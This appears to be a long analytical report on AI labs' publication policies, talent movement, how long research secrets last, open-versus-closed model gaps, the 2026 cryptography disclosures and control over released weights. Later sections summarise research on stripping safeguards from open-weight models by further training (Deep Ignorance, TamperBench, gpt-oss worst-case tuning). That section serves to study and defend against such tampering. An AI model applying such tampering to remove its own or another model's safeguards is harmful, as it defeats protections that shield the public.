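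The figures make DeepMind's hiring and retention look worse than they are. A company's ratio of hires to departures falls as it grows, even if its staff are no less happy. If a tenth of staff leave every year, a company with 1,000 people that hires 1,200 has a ratio of 12 to 1, but once it has 5,000 people and hires 1,000, the ratio is 2 to 1. The starting date may also distort the comparison, because Google announced in April 2023 that it was merging its other AI laboratory, Google Brain, into DeepMind. If Zeki counted Brain's researchers as new arrivals when they updated their profiles, the merger inflated the 12 to 1 ratio. DeepMind's research and engineering staff still grew by about 27 percent a year. Its share of European hires could have fallen a long way simply because Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral were all recruiting in its home market.

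People were already worried about departures from DeepMind well before the embargo. Smith (2023), in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google’s DeepMind*, counted 16 former employees who had founded companies in the previous twelve months, up from seven the year before. Former staff told him that morale was low among researchers whose work was far from any product. One scientist left because he doubted that his fundamental research would survive the push for commercial results. Another, Arthur Mensch, who co-founded Mistral, said that DeepMind was "not innovative enough". An investor said recruiters were calling researchers and promising them $700,000 or $800,000 a year.

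Data for 2023 and 2024 from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that analyses LinkedIn profiles, provide another baseline from before the new rules could have had much effect. DeepMind kept 78 percent of its recruits for at least two years, close to the best figure in the industry. Yet nearly 11 engineers were already moving from DeepMind to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way. Much of that must reflect size, because if every engineer were equally likely to switch, a company with ten times as many engineers as another would lose ten to it for each one it gained.

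The 78 percent also helps with a striking number in Nolan's article. Of the 29 named authors of the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, 13 have left. The paper came out in 2021, about five years earlier. If 78 percent of a group stay for two years and departures continue at that pace, the share left after five years is

0.78^2.5 ≈ 0.54

which would mean about 13 departures out of 29. Famous scientists get more offers than most people, and staff who have been somewhere for years may be more settled than recent recruits, so the match is partly luck. It does suggest that losing 13 of them needs no special explanation. DeepMind had also reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 authors during the preceding year, many of them to work on Gemini, which might annoy a biologist more than an embargo would.

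Comparing DeepMind's own teams would be a better test, because the embargo applied to generative AI and not, as far as anyone has reported, to robotics or biology. Zeki's data allow a rough comparison. Specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, which also handle images or sound, made up 19.2 percent of those who left in the past year and 15.6 percent of those who joined. DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. The embargo could explain this pattern, but so could pay, because rivals were offering the most money to language model specialists. Since two people joined DeepMind for each one who left, about 31 such specialists would have joined for every 19 who left, although Nolan calls the difference in shares a net loss.

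Staff mostly gave other reasons. Three current and two former employees told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, falling morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. One former engineer made a complaint related to the publication rules, saying that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". A paper embargo is part of that change, but lifting it would be unlikely to keep a researcher who hates working on products.

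In the year to August 2026, 25 percent of the leavers joined Anthropic, 21 percent Meta and 14 percent OpenAI. Anthropic holds back findings about capabilities, OpenAI had stopped describing how it built its main models, and Meta had just tightened its publication rules. So at least three in five left for companies that offered no obviously greater freedom to publish. Some may have wanted to publish on safety, which Anthropic encourages, but publication can't have been the deciding reason for most of them.

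Several of the most famous departures in 2026 fit the commercial explanations better. In June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. In August, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop. On the same day, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind, while the next main Gemini model was months late (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). Dean said that working outside a public company left his team freer to make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. Cade Metz of the New York Times, quoted in The Week's *Google* (2026), attributed Dean's move to plentiful venture funding and the chance to run his own company. Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop, which suggests that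 the founders did not leave in protest.

### FAIR and Yann LeCun's departure

Meta's research group FAIR had been one of the most open laboratories in industry. In 2025 it introduced an extra internal review before researchers could release their work, and some employees complained that this limited their scientific freedom. Yann LeCun, who founded the group, considered stepping down that September, according to a report in The Information that The Decoder summarised. In November he announced that he would leave to start his own company.

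LeCun has long argued for open research, so the new publication rules probably displeased him. But the same report said that he was also reacting to the appointment of Shengjia Zhao as chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence laboratories. LeCun had said for years that large language models were the wrong route to human-level AI, while Meta was spending enormous sums on them. He and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also held different views of the Trump administration. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR. LeCun therefore had enough reasons to leave even without the publication rules.

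Yann LeCun's new company was to work on systems that learn how the physical world behaves, the approach he had been urging Meta to take. This suggests that he left mainly to control the direction of his research, although openness may also have mattered. Stern had the same difficulty separating the effects of openness and control over research among biologists.

Meta continued to attract researchers. In 2025 it hired about three people for each one who left, and it was the second most common destination for people leaving DeepMind in the months after FAIR's stricter review became public. Meta was offering very large sums, so these figures can't show that the review was harmless. A company may lose its most committed advocates of open science and replace them by paying more, which would change the group's character without showing up in the totals.

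### Companies that recruit well while publishing little

The available figures don't show that more secretive companies struggle to find and keep staff, as they would be expected to if secrecy were a serious handicap in hiring. The table lists SignalFire's retention rates alongside the ratios of hires to departures that Nolan obtained from Zeki.

| Company | Openness in 2023 and 2024 | Recruits still there after two years | Hires per departure |
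|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published safety research, held back findings on capabilities | 80 percent | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Published widely, before the stricter rules | 78 percent | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | Withheld the methods behind its main models | 67 percent | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | Published widely and released model weights | 64 percent | 3 (2025) |

Meta was the most open of the four in those years and kept the smallest share of its recruits. But its retention figure covers the whole company, which laid off thousands of people in 2023, and SignalFire couldn't separate out the AI staff. Whether OpenAI or DeepMind ranks higher depends on the measure, because OpenAI was growing so quickly that its hires far outnumbered its departures. Four companies are far too few to show that openness makes no difference, but they make it unlikely that a company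 must publish its best work to build a large research staff.

Anthropic's results are the most interesting, because its policy of publishing on safety but not on capabilities is close to the compromise that Ahmed found across the industry. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, credits Anthropic's retention to the autonomy it gives researchers, its tolerance of argument and the popularity of its Claude models among engineers, but these are impressions that the firm did not test. Money also matters, since employees whose shares are rising fast in value have a good reason to stay until they can sell.

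Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence, a far more secretive company. It has said almost nothing about its methods and says it will release no product until it has built a safe superintelligence. Within months it had raised $1 billion with about ten employees. A founder with Sutskever's reputation can apparently attract investors and a small team without promising papers, but he earned that reputation with published work, and such a small team is little evidence of how well a secretive company could recruit 500 people. The company's secrecy also didn't prevent Meta from hiring away its chief executive in 2025.

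Discovery Loop has had a similar start. In *Our Seed Round* (2026), Dean reports thousands of applications within 24 hours of the launch, more than 400 interviews and a team of 43 by December. He credits the team's early progress to a clear mission, good colleagues, enough computing power and the freedom to build things quickly. He does not promise that the company will publish papers. Applicants may assume that the founders will keep publishing as they have in the past, in which case their past openness is still helping them recruit. A funding announcement is also unlikely to mention difficulties in hiring.

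### What researchers say they want

Researchers seldom give publication as their main reason for moving. The reasons Axios collected in August 2026 were money, shares in companies that might soon go public, computing power, influence over what a company builds, and freedom to pursue a preferred technical approach, as well as status and the wish to change the world. People who talk to reporters may exaggerate how much the mission matters to them compared with money, and nobody has surveyed a representative sample of frontier researchers about papers. But reporters who spoke to unhappy DeepMind staff could easily have heard about the embargo if it had been the main grievance.

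Pay at AI companies has grown enough to hide smaller influences on hiring, such as the freedom to publish. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* puts top pay at as much as $500,000 by 2017 and above $700,000 for leading software engineers around 2023. OpenAI later gave retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. If a researcher would give up $60,000 a year for the right to publish, a $1.5 million bonus would make up for losing that right for 25 years. Contracts also make the effect of publication rules harder to see. Fortune (2025) noted that companies were using strict noncompete agreements, which temporarily bar people who leave from working for a rival, to keep researchers. Someone who decided to leave over a new publication rule in April 2025 might not have appeared at another company until well into 2026, and by then there would have been several other reasons to leave.

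Very high offers haven't persuaded everyone. OODA Loop reported that in 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would not match Meta's largest offers, because that would be unfair to equally talented people whom Meta had not approached, and that his employees were staying anyway. By the following summer, according to an Axios source, he was worried that new recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission. A company with that worry might want to offer the right to publish, since Sauermann and Roach's surveys suggest that it would appeal most to people who care less about pay.

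Researchers' power to demand such things may not last. Some told Axios that they had less and less time in which their skills would command a premium, because AI systems could take over more of the work of building new models. Ahmed's explanation for why companies publish depends on scientists being scarce enough to bargain for it. If companies come to need fewer scientists, they will have less reason to allow papers to attract recruits, and any remaining openness will have to benefit them in some other way.

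## What rivals gain from published research, and how long secrets last

Companies that publish to recruit researchers also inform their competitors. In the earlier invented example, letting 500 researchers publish saved $30 million a year in wages, but losing even a small part of a valuable lead could cancel that saving. How much of its lead a company loses by publishing a result depends on what else a rival needs to use it and how soon the rival would have learned it anyway.

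### From the transformer paper to ChatGPT

Google's transformer paper of June 2017 is the best-known case of a company helping a competitor by publishing. *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) describes how OpenAI used the design to build the language models behind ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. The paper showed that the design worked, and a team that knows an approach can work will keep going when its first attempts fail. It also described the design in enough detail for readers to rebuild it, including settings such as the number of layers. Readers still lacked a huge collection of text, the chips, and engineers who could keep a very large training run from going wrong, and OpenAI needed more than five years to get from the paper to ChatGPT.

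Google already had the data, chips and engineers, and it had the idea first. By January 2022 it had publicised its own large language model, LaMDA, but had not released it. A former Google engineer told Ben Cottier, a researcher who studied how language models spread, that ethical concerns were the most important reason for holding it back. So the paper helps explain how OpenAI could build ChatGPT, but not why Google had no similar product on the market.

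Google concluded that it had published too freely. According to IESE Insight's *Why firms pursue scientific publications, and when they avoid them*, Jeff Dean, then the company's head of AI, told staff in 2023 that OpenAI had kept up with Google's progress by reading its papers, and that Google would now keep findings in-house until its products were on the market. This rule delayed publication, although IESE Insight describes it as an end to sharing. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo two years later suggests that it was still publishing papers.

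A company can also publish an idea but keep its data private. ServiceNow, which sells business software, told Hemmadi that it replaces its own data with public data when it writes up research. Sara Hooker, who ran the research arm of the AI company Cohere, blames secrecy for the fact that closed models lead open ones by more in multimodal work than in text. Companies began developing text models while they were still publishing freely, she argues, but started on multimodal models after they had begun to withhold research. She may be right, although images and video are also expensive to collect and process, which would favour rich companies even if everyone published freely.

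### What publication contributed to the copies of GPT-3

OpenAI published the settings of GPT-3, the language model it announced in 2020, but withheld the training code and weights. Cottier examined nine models of this type. Their developers almost always disclosed the design and settings, but they kept the training code private for five of the models and released the full training data for only one.

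EleutherAI, the group that released its data, relied mostly on part-time contributors. It finished its model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in February 2022, and based the settings on GPT-3's because it lacked the resources to search for good ones. Cottier's best guess is that this saved two weeks, with a 90 percent range of zero to six weeks. If OpenAI had also published its code, EleutherAI might have finished two months sooner. Meta, which was building its own copy of GPT-3, would have gained only about two weeks because it had more engineers, and they were more experienced. The shortage of ready-made training data delayed EleutherAI by perhaps another four weeks.

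Cottier also estimated that published settings were worth about 8 percent of the computing cost of copying a model, with a range of 1 to 20 percent. For GPT-3, that came to roughly $440,000. If the same share applied to a hypothetical $1 billion training run, each rival would save $80 million, well above the $30 million in wages. The share is probably smaller for the richest companies today, because they can test settings on small models first.

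These are one researcher's guesses about what would otherwise have happened, and they can't be tested. But it is plausible that, in general, less experienced rivals gain most from code and practical details. The leading companies already had equivalent code, and Cottier was 90 percent confident that other groups' late releases would speed them up by no more than a month. A new idea that made training much cheaper would help even the leaders, since they would not already have it. In his view, published weights helped people who wanted to study or adapt a model but did little for companies training the next one.

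### How secrets get out without a paper

Rivals may independently discover what a company keeps secret. In July 2026 Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, that its researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team, with help from GPT-5.6, had attacked the same scheme by a different mathematical route. HAWK's weakness would probably have become public even if Anthropic had not published the attack. But such cases are a biased sample, because a secret that nobody else has found leaves no public trace.

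Staff take knowledge with them when they change employers. Aidan Gomez, one of the transformer paper's eight authors, later co-founded Cohere, and he would have known how to build a transformer even if the paper had never appeared. Many people who leave Google DeepMind join rivals such as Anthropic. A contract can forbid departing staff to take documents, but they will still remember which experiments failed, which can save a new employer months of computing. These moves show that knowledge could easily spread between companies, but they don't show how much rivals have learned this way.

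Distillation copies what a model can do by training another model on its answers. A rival needs only hosted access to do this, and it learns fairly little about how the developer built the original. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2026, and the Trump administration promised a crackdown on Chinese companies that use it, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that by April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026).

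Mark Zuckerberg thinks the companies are wrong to treat distillation as harmful. He wrote in August that it was important to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Meta had struggled to keep up with the three companies, so it stood to gain from a permissive rule and they from a strict one. Keeping papers secret offers little protection against distillation, because the rival learns from the product.

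Theft is the hardest channel to assess because thieves have no reason to announce it and victims may not want to. A rival would learn about as much from stolen notes as from a paper, but stolen weights would give it the finished model. In December 2026, Anthropic published a joint statement with OpenAI that mentioned tightening security around the two companies' most capable models (Anthropic, 2026). The statement is evidence that they worry about unauthorised access, but not of how often it happens.

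News of a discovery can also spread before its details do. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that an Anthropic engineer shared a link to an unpublished statement by a panel of 21 cryptography experts in late November 2026. Elon Musk passed on rumours that an AI company had cracked RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, and Germany's cybersecurity agency began examining the claim. According to Zvi (2026) in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, several of the rumours were unfounded, but companies did turn out to be holding back discoveries about encryption. A rival that believed the rumours would have known roughly what to research.

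### What an embargo buys

An invented example shows how such leaks limit the value of an embargo. Suppose a secret has a 10 percent chance of escaping each month by one route or another. The chance that it survives six months is

0.9^6 ≈ 0.53

and on average it lasts 1 / 0.1 = 10 months.

A company with a six-month embargo would then publish before any rival knew the secret 53 percent of the time. Counting the month in which the secret escapes, the embargo would give the company an average of 4.7 months of exclusive use, and publishing after six months would give up the remaining 5.3 months it could have expected. Doubling the embargo to a year would add only 2.5 months, because the secret has usually escaped before the year ends.

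Better security helps, but it can't stop rivals from making the discovery themselves. If independent discovery accounts for half of the monthly risk, a company that stopped every leak and theft would still face a risk of 5 percent a month. Its secrets would last 20 months on average, and 74 percent would survive the six-month embargo.

Real risks are less regular than in this example. They probably jump when the company launches a product that rivals can study, and they should rise as AI speeds up everyone's research. The example also treats every escape as equally bad. An engineer who changes jobs informs one competitor, whereas a paper informs all of them at once, including small groups that could never have hired the engineer. So an embargo may still be useful after one rival has learned the secret.

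An embargo gives a company time to release a product and, if it wants, to file for a patent before publishing, as ServiceNow sometimes does. The company's lead lasts a little longer than the embargo because rivals need time to turn the paper into a working model. The authors usually still get credit once the paper is published.

### How far open-weight models trail

The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. But it measures ability, which a rival can match through its own ideas, more computing power or distillation without learning how the leader did it.

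The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the world's strongest model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test was generous, because the open model counted as a match if it scored higher than the older model in at least 5 percent of random resamplings of the benchmark results. When Epoch AI required the open model's actual score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

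The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, got a larger figure. CAISI (2026) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Its method comes from school testing, where examiners estimate pupils' abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

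p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has an even chance on a task that exactly matches its ability. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some private ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones.

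*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives another estimate, using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which also combines several benchmarks. In June 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored as well as GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2.

Open models seem to be further behind at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in a study listed on its *Open-weight models* page.

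| Measured by | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General, DeepSeek V4 Pro only | 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | August 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
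| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

A lag of months can also mean a large difference in ability. In July, the British institute and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer was about to release with open weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a 41-task test of writing attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, the best models achieved the most serious result in about 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none.

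The higher estimates are probably closer to the truth. Models with similar scores can perform differently in use, and *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) bases its forecast partly on the view that closed models are more robust and more generally useful than open models with the same scores. The measurements also exclude unreleased models, so the leaders' real lead is longer than any figure in the table.

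Even so, a six-month embargo is about as long as the measured gap. By the time the paper appears, developers of open-weight models may already have a model about as good as the one the method helped build, though they can still use the paper to improve their next one. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap rose from three months to four while companies were becoming more secretive. That is consistent with secrecy lengthening leads, but a one-month change is too small to be strong evidence.

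### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Misuse is a separate problem from competition, because only the criminal gains when a company's research is used to break into a hospital's computers, whereas the public may gain when a rival uses it to build a better chatbot, even though the company loses money. A lead over competitors earns money for as long as it lasts, but keeping research from attackers for a while does little good unless defenders use the time to protect themselves.

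Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether publishing a finding helps attackers or defenders more. The answer depends, among other things, on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would discover the knowledge on their own. They found that AI researchers had borrowed many of their ideas about publishing from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often favours defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers can't assume the same about their own work. A software company can fix a flaw and send the repair to every user, but nobody can update people's hearing when someone publishes a better way to imitate voices.

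AI may be weakening the case for disclosure in software too. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Defenders may therefore have less time to get a fix installed after publishing it.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

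Anthropic made three disclosures about cryptography in 2026. It published two sets of findings in full and withheld the methods behind the other, which makes the three a good test case for Shevlane and Dafoe's question.

The attack on HAWK was easy to publish because HAWK was only a candidate for a future standard. No system in use depended on it, and the people choosing the standard could take the weakness into account. Matthew Green, a cryptographer quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was then moving to new ones.

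On 30 November Anthropic published papers on a theoretical attack against two of the new "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind the standards and needs a quantum computer far beyond any that exists. Publishing the papers gave defenders years to study them and gave attackers almost nothing they could use.

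The joint statement of 5 December concerned weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet, which researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had found separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their own methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies were bringing forward their own move to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

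By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, there was a good case for withholding the methods. A defence existed but would take months or years to install. Defenders could start installing it on the strength of the warning alone, so publishing the method would have helped mainly attackers. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, supported this kind of delay but opposed slowing the research itself (Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*).

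Secrecy is vulnerable to independent discovery. Goldwasser doubted that anyone could confine mathematical discoveries to a handful of AI companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". The statement leaves open whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, but if they found something within months of each other, a third could too. At the invented rate of 10 percent a month, a secret would have a 48 percent chance of lasting the seven months to the end of June 2027, and many organisations will take longer than that to change their systems. If the weaknesses affect encryption, an attacker could also record messages now and read them later.

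Telling the US government first may mean telling attackers as well as defenders. The National Security Agency (NSA), which on 2 December urged a faster move to the new standards, protects American networks but also breaks foreign codes, so other governments might reasonably consider it an attacker.

Withholding the details also caused problems. The companies and the government would not say whether the discoveries broke any standard or only weakened the assumptions behind it, and without an answer, speculation became increasingly alarming (Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Cryptocurrency prices plunged. An American official assured reporters that people did not need to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*). Organisations that could not replace all their cryptography at once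 had no way of knowing which parts to replace first.

Google had published only part of its work in March 2026, when it disclosed new estimates of how large a quantum computer would have to be to threaten cryptocurrencies. Sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) explains that Google kept the attack's design secret but published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check a claim about the attack without learning how to carry it out. A similar proof in December could have settled how serious the weaknesses were, but publishing it would have meant revealing what the attack could break, which Anthropic and OpenAI were also keeping secret.

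## Who controls a model after release

Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their cryptographic methods secret partly because they had not released the models that found them. Once a company lets outsiders use its research or its model, how much control it keeps depends on what it has given them.

| What outsiders get | Who chooses the users | Who can watch for misuse | Who can refuse requests | Who can correct faults | Who can withdraw it |
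|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The company | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| A paper | Each builder, for its own model | Each builder, for its own model | Each builder, for its own model | Each builder, for its own model | Builders can withdraw their models, but nobody can withdraw the method |
| Hosted access | The company and its hosting partners | The company and its partners, from their records | The company, through training and filters | The company, for all users at once | The company |
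| Open weights | Nobody | Whoever runs each copy | Whoever runs each copy | The company can offer a new version, and each holder decides whether to use it | Nobody |

A company that releases nothing has full control of its model in principle, though an employee could still misuse it or a thief could steal it. Publishing a paper doesn't weaken that control, but it lets readers build models the company doesn't control, as when OpenAI used Google's transformer. Few readers can afford to build one, so control of these new models goes mostly to other well-funded organisations.

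When a company hosts a model, it can close accounts, search its records for signs of an attack, and filter out dangerous requests or answers. A fix on the server reaches every user at once. Users lose some privacy as a result. For example, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days when they use Claude Fable 5 so that it can study attempts to get round the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company's control is also incomplete. Users can lie about who they are or split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, and if the company switches off the model, they keep what they have already made with it, including any models they trained on its answers.

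Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without filters or records, and the developer can't know what they do with it. But the largest models need expensive machines, so users often pay a hosting company to run them, and that company can keep records and refuse requests much as the developer would. If one host refuses a customer, the customer can try another or rent computers and run the model themselves.

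### GPT-2 and release by stages

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages during 2019. In February it published a paper and the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters, or weights. It held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, then the full version in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse of the versions already public, and the company could have stopped releasing larger ones if they had found much.

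In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two students at Brown University, released their own full-size model before OpenAI released its version. They explained in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that they had built it from OpenAI's published description with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Publishing that description had therefore limited how long OpenAI could control the weights.

OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused by November. This could mean that delaying the full model was unnecessary, or that GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be of much use to a propagandist. Releasing in stages is most informative when the next version is only slightly more capable than the last, since a company can learn little about a much stronger model from a harmless small one. A company can also halt a staged release partway,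 but it cannot recall the versions it has already published.

### Why a company can't recall weights

Each download of the weights is a complete copy that works without any connection to the developer. If a website deletes the files, anyone who has them can upload them elsewhere. People also make altered copies. The software company Unsloth, for example, offers compressed versions of Meta's latest open-weight model on its page *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

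A developer that discovers a serious danger in a model it has released could ask everyone to delete it. But if 100,000 people have the model and ten of them intend to misuse it, those ten are the least likely to comply, so the danger would remain even if everyone else deleted their copies. Releasing a corrected version has the same weakness, because an attacker would keep the old one even if careful businesses installed the update.

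In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to researchers who applied for them. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, as Vincent reported in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the models continued to circulate.

A licence is a legal promise about how someone will use a model's files. To enforce it, the developer must discover the violation, identify the person responsible and bring a case in a court with power over that person. For example, Reuters (2024) reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model for gathering and processing intelligence, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised but could do little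 about it.

Licences are easier to enforce against established businesses than against other users. A company that hosts models has to advertise, has an address and money, and probably has lawyers who read the terms. A clause that makes large hosts pay is therefore easier to enforce than one that forbids attacks on power stations, although the ban on attacks matters far more for safety.

### Safeguards that survive further training

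Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further, which can remove the safeguards its developer added. Researchers have therefore looked for protection that is harder to undo, mainly by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model.

The strongest public test of this idea in 2025 was *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological weapons removed. To filter the text, they flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, then used a second program to choose which of these to discard. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training, and the models trained on filtered text did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

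The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, and were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after the main training. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 percent of the roughly 550 billion on which the models originally trained, and a government with more text and money might get further. Filtering therefore makes restoring the knowledge more expensive, but not impossible.

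The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone included it in their input. This is a serious limitation for newer models that act as agents, carrying out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. An agent may be able to look up a fact it never learned in training. It would still lack practical knowledge that isn't on the web, and a host could block some searches, but people running the model themselves could give it any documents they had.

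Other experiments produced smaller effects or used smaller models. Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reported that filtering removed about a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues steered what a model learned about a chosen subject into one set of weights and then erased those weights. They tested this on a model with 254 million parameters, using biology articles from Wikipedia as a stand-in for dangerous material. Restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many training steps as after an older method of making models forget. The technique may help where filters miss some documents, but it may not work as well in a model thousands of times larger.

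Comparing such defences has been difficult because each team tended to choose its own tests. *TamperBench* (2026) used a common procedure to apply nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including some that researchers had hardened against it. Triplet was among the best of the defences that developers can add after the main training. A common test makes it harder for a developer to call a defence strong when it has survived only one weak attack.

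Computer security is probably the hardest subject to filter. A model that can repair faulty code must be able to recognise the fault, and an attacker needs the same ability. Removing everything useful for an attack would also make the model a worse programmer, which few developers would accept.

A developer can instead assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and measure what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. The result was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. This is a sensible test for a decision that can't be reversed, but it measures only what the researchers could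 achieve at the time, and people who hold the weights can apply methods invented years later.

### Meta from Llama to Muse Spark Open

After the leak, Meta made open release its policy. In July 2023 it let anyone download Llama 2 and use it commercially, except that companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence. It released larger and better Llama models in 2024, including one with 405 billion parameters. Llama 4 met with disappointment when it came out in April 2025, and Meta never released Behemoth, the largest model announced in that series. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

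The first Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, was closed. People could use it through Meta's assistant, and a few developers had a private preview of the API. *Life After Llama* called the change a significant loss for developers, because Meta had been the leading American champion of open weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* judged the remaining risks acceptable for a model deployed within Meta AI. That judgement did not automatically apply to downloadable weights, because outsiders could run them without Meta's filters.

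Meta then released weights again in August, starting with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, change and sell the software with very few conditions. Hugging Face (2026), the main website for sharing open-weight models, recommended it for private work on a user's own machine. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta was trying to reassure investors and regain momentum after its models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg had also argued publicly that a few companies should not hold so much power.

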